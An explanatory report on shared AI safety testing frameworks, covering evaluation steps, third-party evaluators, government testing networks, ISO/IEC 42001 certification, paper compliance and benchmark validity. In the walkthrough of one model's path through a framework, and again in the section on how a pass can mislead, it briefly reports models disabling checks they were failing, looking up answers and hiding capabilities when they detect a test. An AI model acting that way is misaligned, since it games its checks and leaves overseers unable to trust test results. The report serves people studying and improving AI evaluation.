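# Shared AI Safety Testing Frameworks: Telling Genuine Evaluation from Compliance Paperwork

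## What is a shared AI testing framework?

A shared AI testing framework is a set of tests, scoring rules or procedures that evaluators apply to AI models from more than one developer. Developers are the companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and evaluators are whoever runs or judges the tests. Governments, industry bodies and independent groups have set up such frameworks because the most capable models, known as frontier models, might help people do serious harm, for example by attacking computer systems or making biological weapons. Another reason is that outsiders cannot easily check a developer's claim that its model is safe.

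A framework can lead a developer to delay a release after a worrying result, or to add protections and test again. But a developer can also run every test, file every report and release the same model it would have released anyway. This is paper compliance, which means meeting the framework's documentary requirements without reducing the risk. The two cases can look alike from outside because both produce scores and reports.

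### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. *Best Practice* (2026) is an international guide to running evaluations from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government testing bodies. It distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way. Testers use a separate kind of test for safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. They attack the safeguards, and a prompt that gets past them is called a jailbreak.

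Test results about a model's behaviour or safeguards are easily mistaken for results about its ability. If a model refuses to write malicious software, the refusal is evidence about its behaviour and safeguards but almost no evidence about its ability, which anyone with a working jailbreak could then use. For this reason the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sometimes has to break a model's safeguards before it can measure what the model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI wrote before 2025, describes the institute's methods.

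Some evaluations test people as well as models. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with a model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and need careful design, so nobody can run one for every danger. UK AISI uses them to work out what level of model ability should cause concern, and tracks that ability with cheaper automated tests.

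### One model's path through a framework

A developer might let a government institute test a new model before release to check whether a novice could use it to break into computer systems.

The evaluator first writes down the test's purpose and exactly what it should measure. "Hacking ability" is too broad. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of low ability in the others. If the concern is novice attackers, the prompts should resemble what a novice would write. The evaluator then picks the tests, often from public collections. Some of these are saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best models. Others are contaminated, meaning that the model was trained on the questions, or on others in the same format, and scores higher than it would on unfamiliar questions.

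The next step is elicitation, in which an evaluator tries to bring out a model's full ability. The evaluator may reword prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, or build software around it that lets it use tools and correct its own errors. If the evaluator does too little of this, the test understates what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Practising on the tasks used in the final test inflates the score, so evaluators keep practice tasks and test tasks separate. UK AISI wrote that it was still far from being able to claim that it could bring out a model's full ability.

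The evaluator then runs the tests on a small sample to catch faults before running them in full. Early results determine how deep the testing goes. In UK AISI's scheme, automated tests take a few days. A surprising result leads to a week or two of manual work, and a large jump in ability can justify several weeks of expert probing and human studies. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep complete logs and read them, because a good score may not reflect ability. Models have been known to look up answers online or disable the checks they were failing. They may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests they are being tested.

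Scoring is simple for some tasks. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model passes if it finds an item hidden in a target computer system. For open-ended answers, experts write a rubric that sets out what a full or partial answer contains, and a second AI model usually grades the answers. People should also grade a sample to check that the automatic grader agrees with them. Even a sound score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because ten per cent may be weak or alarming depending on how human experts and earlier models did on the same tasks.

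The evaluator can now compare the result with a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer or government must take a specified action. UK AISI aimed to define in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold. Developers set out their own thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that link test results to safeguards and release decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these policies typically have two stages. The developer first assesses whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer's internal teams carry out both stages. An outside evaluator may contribute evidence, but the company decides whether to release the model.

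The process ends with a report. In early 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out what members of the international network agreed a report should contain: a separate description of each evaluation and its elicitation, enough detail about method for others to repeat the work, a frank statement of uncertainty, and headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. How much to withhold remained an open question, since a full description of a successful jailbreak would also show others how to carry it out.

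The NAAIMES network's guide gives detailed advice on choosing, running and debugging automated tests, but interpreting the results is outside its scope. The developer or the government therefore has to decide what a score means for a release, and that decision determines whether the test matters.

### Who does the testing

Auditors in other industries distinguish between first, second and third parties, and people in AI have borrowed these terms without agreeing on what they mean. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, defines the first party as a company that audits its own product. A second party is involved through a contract, such as a public agency that buys a facial recognition system or a firm the agency hires to check the system for bias. A third party is an ostensibly independent body whose specific job is to carry out the audit, usually against existing standards.

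*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses "second-party" differently, to mean an evaluator working under contract. A consultancy that a developer pays to test its model can therefore be a third party in one document and a second party in another. This report uses the broader, more practical definition, in which a third-party evaluator belongs to neither the developer nor its customers. Such an evaluator is not necessarily independent, because the developer may still pay for the evaluation, choose the questions or edit the report.

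Third parties also do different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum lists checking the developer's own tests, testing the model by other methods, and lending the developer expertise or staff. The Forum says this last job is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity at busy times. A developer can truthfully call any of these a third-party assessment, so a reader learns little from the phrase alone.

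A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, a third party with access similar to that of a developer's employees. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. A few weeks later the team published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

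### The kinds of framework in use

Government institutes run some of the best-known shared tests, and the international network is where they try to agree on methods. It dates from November 2024, when its name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 a UK government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, announced the present name and the UK's role as coordinator. "Safety" went out of the title and "measurement" came in. Members do not all want the same thing from the work. The British release dwells on public trust and adoption, whereas NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes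 American participation as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. (NIST is the US standards agency, and houses the American testing centre.)

So far the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has used its joint tests to work out how to test models. For its first pilot it chose Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and said that it was exploring technical questions rather than seeking new safety results. Members then tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, which the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes as an attempt to build a shared and better way of testing. The most recent exercise tested AI agents, systems that use tools and take a series of steps on their own. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*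 (2026) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK led those on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages, two others judged them, and human annotators then reviewed the results.

Members of the shared framework did not have an equal say. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated the dataset into Kiswahili, but the lead institutes set the framework and ran the tests. The automatic graders disagreed with human reviewers most on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. It therefore matters who writes the scoring rules, because a grader that works well in English may be unreliable for many of the world's users.

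Industry rubrics, another kind of framework, standardise how people rate a finding but leave the choice of tests open. For example, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates how dangerous a jailbreak is. Public leaderboards and scorecards compare models or companies, as the non-profit Future of Life Institute does with the grades in its AI Safety Index. None of these has legal force, so their influence depends on whether developers, customers and journalists pay attention.

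Some laws require developers to evaluate their models. The European Union's AI Act does so for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that calls for valid and reproducible evaluations. Elsewhere, legal duties seldom involve an outside evaluator. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions, of which ninety allow or prescribe self-assessment and thirty allow an independent third party, with some overlap where the law offers a choice. Pressure for more outside evaluation is growing, and California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary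 commitments. In September 2026, technology executives signed a White House accord whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets voluntary standards that include independent audits, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

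### Why developers and governments want common tests

The main reason to share a testing framework is to make results comparable. If two companies test for the same danger with different tasks and different graders, nobody can say which model is more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards already makes results hard to compare. Using identical tests does not entirely solve this, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. NAAIMES therefore recommends that evaluators always score outputs by the same rules, but let prompts differ between models when the aim is to measure each model's maximum capability.

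Shared tests also save money, because good tasks need experts to write them and third-party evaluators are often short of staff and computing power. Free software such as Inspect, from the UK institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore, includes many public tests. A shared framework also gives people a common vocabulary. At present, some use "benchmark" for a single test and "evaluation" for the whole activity, while others use the words differently. Government departments have the same needs when they build or buy AI systems. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), presents a public-sector testing framework as a baseline that any department can adapt.

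The same post warns that testing "isn't just a box to tick". Once a score has consequences, people start optimising for it. A developer can, for example, train a model on material that resembles the test. Evaluators drift towards whatever a machine can grade easily, and NAAIMES cautions that a convenient proxy may then displace what they set out to measure. A developer whose model scores just under a threshold has little reason to try harder to elicit its capabilities, since extra effort can only push the result over. A shared framework spreads these weaknesses as efficiently as good practice, because everyone relies on the same test.

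Passing an evaluation is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. In its early account, UK AISI judged the science too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. Doubts have persisted as the field has grown. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported open questions about the state of the science and the independence of the people doing it.

### What to look for in a framework

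Whether a framework does more than generate paperwork depends on seven things:

- Valid tests, which measure the danger in question and would probably flag a model that really posed it.
- Binding thresholds, so that a bad result obliges somebody to act.
- Sound scoring, with rules that different graders apply in the same way and that do not bury a serious finding in an average.
- Independent evaluators, who can reach an unwelcome conclusion without losing their income or their next contract.
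- Adequate access to the model, its safeguards and the developer's own evidence.
- Public results, with enough detail for outsiders to judge the conclusion and to see where the developer has cut something.
- Routes of challenge, through which someone other than the developer can dispute a result and get an answer.

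## What must a test do to reduce risk?

A test reduces risk only if it finds a dangerous model and somebody then does something effective about it. A short formula, which is this report's own illustration and not an established result, puts the two together:

share of expected harm removed = s × a

Here, s is sensitivity, the chance that the test flags a dangerous model, and a is the chance that a flag leads to an effective fix or a hold on release. If a test catches 60% of dangerous models and half of those flags lead to an effective response, it removes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30%, of the expected harm. If either number is zero, the test removes none of the expected harm, even if it is thoroughly documented.

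Because the two numbers multiply, raising the lower one removes more harm than raising the higher one by the same amount. A very good test (s = 0.9) in a company that seldom acts on it (a = 0.1) removes 9% of the harm. Making the test perfect would raise that to only 10%, whereas getting the company to act on flags twice as often would raise it to 18%.

For a to be much above zero, the result has to reach a person who can stop the release, that person has to use the power, and the fix has to work. A filter that attackers get past within a week removes very little harm, and a two-week hold that ends with the release of the same model only postpones the harm. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that an evaluation should be "not merely diagnostic but decisional", meaning that its results should settle whether a company deploys a system, rolls it back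 or refers the matter upwards. The paper contrasts this with risk assessment, in which an organisation lists possible harms and decides which ones it will accept. It argues that without tests to enforce those decisions, risk remains "largely declarative and symbolic".

Customers can lose the ability to test an AI system by agreeing to its licence. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly bought a system under a licence forbidding any "test or review". Last-minute negotiations removed the clause. Had it stayed, the school's own s would have been zero, even though it had experts in AI governance on its staff.

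The formula counts every dangerous model as equally harmful, so a test that catches the milder dangers but misses the worst ones removes less harm than s × a suggests. It also leaves out deterrence: a developer who expects a hard test may build a safer model. That benefit depends on the developer believing that the test would catch a dangerous model and that somebody would act.

### What a pass is worth

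Most people outside a developer hear only that a model passed. How much a pass should reassure them depends on how much more often the test flags dangerous models than safe ones.

If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test with 60% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate will flag 60 of the dangerous models and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 850 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 4.7%. That reduction is useful, but it still leaves considerable risk. If the test's sensitivity were only 10%, 90 dangerous models would pass alongside the same 810 safe ones, and a pass would leave the chance of danger unchanged at 10%.

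| Sensitivity (false alarms 10%) | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 810 | 1.2% | 50% |
| 60% | 40 | 810 | 4.7% | 40% |
| 10% | 90 | 810 | 10% | 10% |

A pass can even raise the probability that a model is dangerous. If sensitivity fell to 5%, below the false-alarm rate, a model that passed would have a 10.5% chance of being dangerous, slightly higher than an untested model. This could happen if the more dangerous models were also better at detecting tests and hiding their capabilities.

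The bottom row of the table also shows a weakness in s × a. If the developer holds back every flagged model, the uninformative test still removes 10% of the expected harm, but so would holding back one model in ten at random. A test that flagged every model would have perfect sensitivity and would remove all the harm, but only by stopping every release. Anyone judging a test therefore needs to know its false-alarm rate as well as its sensitivity.

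False alarms also tend to make a test less effective, because staff who have seen many of them have a reason to dismiss the next flag. In the 60% example, 90 of the 150 flags are false. If only 1% of models were dangerous, the same test would flag 6 dangerous models and 99 safe ones, so about 94% of its flags would be false.

### How a pass can add risk

People act on passes too. A developer that trusts the result may take away a filter, let the model use more tools or sell it to more customers. Suppose such changes make a dangerous model that slipped through more harmful by a fraction r. The share of expected harm that the test removes is then:

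s × a − (1 − s) × r

The second part is the damage from relaxing safeguards on the dangerous models that the test missed. Suppose the developer acts effectively on every flag from the uninformative test, with s at 0.1, but relaxes enough after a pass to raise the harm from missed models by a quarter. The sum is 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.125, so expected harm is 12.5% higher than it would be without the test. With s at 0.6 and the same behaviour, the test still halves expected harm. For the uninformative test, any relaxation that raises the harm from missed models by more than about 11% outweighs the benefit.

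The way a framework presents its results affects how cautious people remain. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco warn that combining many measurements into one score invites overconfidence, because a model can improve on one dimension while getting worse on another and the total will hide it. They also cite the Volkswagen scandal, which came to light in 2015. The carmaker's engineers had written software that detected emissions tests and changed how the vehicle ran until the test ended. The cars passed, but their results were almost worthless as evidence of emissions on the road.

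Volkswagen was eventually caught cheating on emissions tests, but mistaken passes in AI testing may be harder to discover, because developers and governments put far more effort into testing models before release than into monitoring them afterwards. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report for this imbalance and conclude that there is little evidence on whether the results of pre-release tests still hold once people are using the models.

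### Why testing drifts into paperwork

A test that gives no useful warning can still benefit the company that passes it, because the company can show the result to customers, regulators and courts. Sociologists studied this kind of arrangement long before AI companies existed.

Meyer and Rowan's classic paper *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) separates an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, policies and written procedures, from the work people do each day. They argue that organisations adopt formal structures partly to coordinate work, as the usual theory held, but also because society regards them as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. They call these accepted ideas about how to run things "myths", because people take them for granted without checking their results. In one of their examples, organisations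 adopted safety programmes as safety became a public issue and as professions and programmes grew up around it. They write that using an accepted technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

General rules often fit particular work badly, and a close check would expose the mismatch. Organisations deal with this by letting their formal structure diverge from the actual work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they write, and hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspection also becomes ceremonial, because a real inspection might find something embarrassing. An AI developer would be doing much the same if it reported how many tests it ran and how many experts it hired, but never tried to find out how many dangerous models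 those tests would miss.

Organisations are more prone to this when buyers cannot easily judge the product, because survival then depends less on the product's quality and more on keeping everyone's confidence. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit it in law, which is much harder to do with a high school graduate. Tests for catastrophic risk are also hard to judge. If a developer releases a model and no disaster follows, the test may have worked, the model may have been harmless all along, or the danger may not have surfaced yet. Tests for everyday failures, such as leaking customers' data, are easier to judge. These differences can change over time, because organisations and the people around them sometimes make standards clearer and sometimes make them vaguer.

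None of this requires dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan argue that the confidence people show in ceremonial structures is "in no way fraudulent", and that it may be the most reasonable way to get them to do their best. An outsider who finds a developer's safety staff sincere and hard-working has therefore learned little about whether the tests work. The paper is theoretical, though. It illustrates its propositions with examples from schools, hospitals and businesses, and does not measure how often decoupling occurs.

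*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) argues that auditing spread because of political demands for accountability and control, which "live uneasily" with what auditors can do. Organisations then formalise their work so that auditors can check it, sometimes with harmful side effects. For example, according to a summary of Power's findings from the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, value-for-money audits were supposed to examine whether policies achieved their aims, but in practice they tended to look at measurable outputs and costs. AI evaluators drift towards easily graded tests in a similar way. They might start by asking whether a model could help someone make a weapon and end up reporting the percentage of chemistry questions it answered correctly.

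This slide differs from Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. In Power's example, the slide can happen without anyone aiming at a measure, because auditors can only check what is checkable. Critics have since asked how such effects last and change over time. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers with a model in which making an audit trail is itself a formative process, so the effects should be studied in the small routines people use to produce records.

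Governments can encourage the drift by requiring tests without defining what makes a good one. El Filali and Bedar find this pattern on both sides of the Atlantic. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but gives little guidance on what the evaluations should contain. El Filali and Bedar think this is understandable, since detailed rules would soon be out of date. But it leaves developers to define the tests they must pass.

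A more cynical possibility is that some policymakers do not expect much to change. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* proposes that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show, which challenges the usual assumption that they mean what they say. The idea is hard to test because a silent expectation leaves no record, but it would help explain a rule that nobody enforces or complains about.

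### Two gaps

Meyer and Rowan were mostly concerned with organisations that say one thing and do another. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between policy and practice. They argue that the attention it gets has obscured a gap between means and ends, where an organisation does what its policy promises but the policy does not achieve its purpose. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a systematic review, describes the same problem in research and development.

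A developer has a gap between policy and practice if it promises to test every major model and then skips one, or if it runs the test and ignores a result its policy says it must act on. It has a gap between means and ends if it runs every test on time, acts on every result as its policy requires and publishes them all, but the tests cannot detect the danger. Broken promises mostly appear in the formula as a low value of a, while a gap between means and ends appears as a low value of s or as a fix that does not work.

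The two gaps need different checks. An auditor can find broken promises by comparing a company's policy with its records. To find a policy that misses its goal, someone has to check the test itself, for instance by running it on models already known to be dangerous or by comparing past passes with what happened after those models were released. That is harder and much less common in ordinary compliance work.

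Bromley and Powell think the gap between means and ends is now more common and more consequential than the gap between what organisations say and what they do. Outsiders increasingly demand that organisations do what they say, so hypocrisy has become harder to sustain. But where nobody can see clearly whether the means serve the end, trying to monitor everything makes internal structures more complex, keeps the organisation constantly reforming itself, and often diverts resources from its core goals. If they are right, a safety framework that gains a committee every year and a new version every few months is not necessarily getting better at catching dangerous models. Writing the new versions may take up the time of people who would otherwise be improving the tests.

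### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known international certificate for AI governance illustrates the gap between means and ends. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and its electrical counterpart, the IEC (ISO, 2023). The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes with which an organisation runs its AI work. To be certified, a company has to assess its risks, choose controls to reduce them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

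The company sets its own AI objectives and the boundaries of the system that the auditor will examine. It can leave out controls on the standard's reference list if it documents why. ISO notes in its definitions that a control may not always have the intended effect. It also writes that an organisation conforming to the standard "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability", which is a modest and accurate claim. Nothing in such a system sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

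In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained the certificate from Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification firm (Anthropic, 2025). The company described it as independent validation that it had put in place a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks. That description is fair, because the certificate covers the framework. But the announcement also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements, so a hurried reader could easily think Schellman had checked how Claude, Anthropic's model, behaves. Readers can easily make the same mistake about an outside review that looks only at whether a developer followed its own safety procedures.

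Standards bodies know about this confusion. ISO (2025) issued a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the firms that grant these certificates, while certification of AI products falls under ISO/IEC 17065. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 lets a product certifier use a management-system certificate to avoid duplicate testing. That saves work where both schemes examine the same procedures, but the certificate cannot replace a test of the model that nobody has run. The draft also forbids certifiers to sell advice on AI management or risk management to the companies they certify, which addresses a conflict of interest but does not narrow the gap between means and ends.

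European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* addresses a query about canned tomatoes and milk bottles. Under the general standard for management-system certifiers, on which the AI version builds, a company may not put the certification mark on a product's packaging, and certifiers need rules for any written statement that appears there. These rules are meant to stop shoppers from thinking that someone has certified the product itself. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to packaging is probably the web page where the developer sells it.

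The certificate covers only management. Good management may well help make models safe, but there is little evidence that it reliably does. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work that separates audits of a company's processes from audits of the technology, and note that researchers on the two seldom talk to each other. Their method examines both, and they tried it on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They assumed, as a widely accepted premise, that better processes cause better outcomes, and said that proving it would need long-running studies across many fields.

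A working management system could plausibly raise a, because it specifies who must respond when a test finds a problem. It raises s only if the company uses it to find better tests. A buyer can therefore treat the certificate as some evidence that a company would act on a bad test result, but as very little evidence that its tests would detect a problem.

### When paperwork earns its keep

Records have uses that *s* × *a* leaves out, since the formula covers only one test of one model. If a model causes harm and the victims sue, a file showing that a test flagged the danger and that a named manager released the model anyway is powerful evidence. Without it, the court has to rely on people's memories. Managers who know that such a file exists may also take flags more seriously, which would raise *a* before anything goes wrong. But the same file can protect the developer, because following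 accepted procedure helps to fend off claims of negligence, as Meyer and Rowan observed. Records are therefore more likely to help the victims if the court considers whether the test was any good, and not only whether the developer ran it.

Full logs also help when a model passes a test and then causes harm. Investigators can work out why the test missed the problem, and evaluators can build a more sensitive test for the next model. El Filali and Bedar count the tests, thresholds and grading rules as part of the evidence, which is useful for internal audit, outside assurance and analysis after an incident. They warn that without these records, accountability declines into "informal judgment and retrospective justification".

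Testing must also leave a record that later inspectors can check. Ho and colleagues describe the rules for US federal agencies that use high-impact AI. Before deployment, an agency must test the system in conditions that resemble real use and write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits, risks and data. An independent reviewer within the agency then checks the assessment. After deployment, the agency must keep monitoring the system. Writing down what a system is supposed to do before anyone knows the results lets a reviewer compare the two later. But the written statement alone does not make the system work, and laws requiring bias audits of hiring software offer some direct evidence that publishing a document can change little.

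Paperwork is worth the effort when people write the records at the time, before they know the outcome, and keep the failures and raw results along with the summary. Someone outside the team that ran the test must also have access to the records, a reason to read them, and the power to act on what they show.

Most of these benefits arrive after something has gone wrong, so their value also depends on the kind of harm at stake. The delay may be acceptable for a customer-service model that sometimes leaks personal data, because the failures are frequent and fairly small, and the developer can learn from each one and compensate the people affected. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, the lesson could come too late and the damages could exceed anything a company can pay. Records of near misses are still valuable there, but they cannot make up for a test that misses the danger or a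 flag that nobody acts on before release.

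## Do the tests measure the danger?

A test can flag dangerous models only if its score tracks the danger it is meant to measure. Researchers call this construct validity. The term comes from psychology, where a construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. In AI testing, the construct might be a model's ability to help a novice make a pathogen, or its tendency to deceive users. The test produces only a number, such as the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, and someone has to argue that this number is good evidence about the construct.

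That argument can fail even when the test is well made. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of biology tests that plant errors in published laboratory protocols and score the model on how many it finds. A high score is not direct evidence that the model could help someone work out why their own experiment failed. The two skills probably overlap, but a planted error is in the text, while a real experiment may have failed for a reason that no protocol mentions. A multiple-choice test on dangerous biology can also overstate what a model knows, because the model may pick out an answer it could not have produced without the list. Many people who could not name the capital of Laos, for example, would pick Vientiane from a list that also offered London, Paris and Rome.

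NAAIMES distinguishes construct validity from external validity, which is whether test results carry over to the real world. A hacking exercise could measure a model's skill on a practice network accurately and still mislead people about how well it would do on real networks, where defenders respond. To comply with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers must show that their model evaluations have both external validity and internal validity (roughly, that the result does not come from a flaw in the set-up).

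Psychologists check a new test partly by seeing whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and does not agree too closely with measures of something else. If an anxiety questionnaire ranks people in the same order as a reading test, it is probably measuring how well they read.

### The safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran this second kind of check on AI safety benchmarks. They suspected that many of the benchmarks mostly measured general ability, so that a developer could train a bigger model, get higher safety scores, and advertise them as progress on safety. They called this safetywashing.

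They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of benchmarks along which the models differ most. This mix accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so a model's score on it was a fair summary of its general ability. They set up the safety scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model. Finally, they compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by ability, using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% when two rankings are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other.

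For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Some of their results for chat models were:

| Safety benchmark | What people use it to measure | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for overseeing very capable models | 88.8% |
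| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

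Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability, and verbal arguments about what a benchmark measured were a poor guide to which ones. Even two measures of the same property could differ widely in how closely they were tied to ability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another measure, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of 20.1%. They differ because the Brier score is the sum of two terms, one for calibration and one that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A more accurate model can therefore get a better Brier score without judging its own uncertainty any better.

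Warnings from a benchmark's creators did little to prevent misuse. The bias benchmark BBQ includes one set of questions meant only for comparison with another set, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with model ability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported those scores as a safety metric.

A high correlation with ability does not prove that a test is invalid, because some kinds of safety may improve as models become more able. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that in that case safety researchers should work on problems that making models bigger will not solve. A low correlation does not show that a test is good either, since a random number generator would also have a correlation near zero and would measure nothing.

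We should expect tests of dangerous capabilities to correlate strongly with general ability. The −87.5% correlation for biology means that more capable models knew more of the hazardous material, which is why people worry about them. The method is therefore most useful for checking tests of behaviour. It cannot show whether a test of weapons knowledge predicts how much a model would really help an attacker. Showing that requires something like a human uplift study.

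The exact percentages are out of date, because they come from models such as Llama-3 70B that newer ones have long surpassed. Ren and colleagues expected the correlations to change with new training methods and advised developers to keep checking them. Later work has broadened the criticism. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, makes eight recommendations, including to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 models in more than 500 runs, which showed a gap between benchmark scores and real-world results.

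### When the score becomes the target

Even a valid test can become misleading once people aim at its score (Goodhart's law), even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer trains ten equally safe versions of a model and releases the one that scores highest on a safety test. Quirks in the questions give each version's score a random error, with a standard deviation of two points. The released version's score will then be about three points too high on average, because the developer picked it for that score. A new test with different questions would remove the advantage.

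NIST addresses this problem in an August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), named for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". Under the framework, an organisation first states what it wants to know about an AI system, then chooses or builds tests to find out, rather than following a standard list. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, reports that the draft discusses Goodhart's law and warns that tuning a system to a benchmark may reveal little about its real-world performance. NIST's remedy is to combine several kinds of evaluation, including real-world testing. This should help, because a model that has learned the quirks of one test gains little on another with different quirks.

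Marks, a risk adviser, expects organisations to feel pressure to turn even this framework into a checklist. Before relying on a result, Marks would want to know what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, which assumptions affected the results, and what it left untested. A company that has only followed the procedure will probably find it hardest to explain what it left untested.

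NIST's flexible approach lets each organisation set its own objectives, including easy ones, and gives up much of the comparability that a shared framework is meant to provide. Fixed tests allow comparison but give everyone the same target. One compromise is to keep the construct and scoring rules fixed but regularly replace the questions. This costs more and makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

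NIST is also working on fixed tests. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a separate draft on running them and said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". The international network's guide builds on that draft.

### Scores that are too low or too high

Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. NAAIMES lists several settings that can change the same model's score. One is reasoning effort, which is how much the model works through a problem before answering. Another is the company that hosts the model, because some hosts run compressed versions or limit how much text the model can take in. NAAIMES recommends trying a few questions first and comparing the results with published scores, since a large gap may mean the evaluator has a degraded copy.

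The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time scores 5% on a single attempt, but about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if the scoring rule gives credit for at least one success in ten independent attempts. The higher figure is closer to the danger when an attacker can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked. The lower figure is more relevant if a single failure would get the attacker caught.

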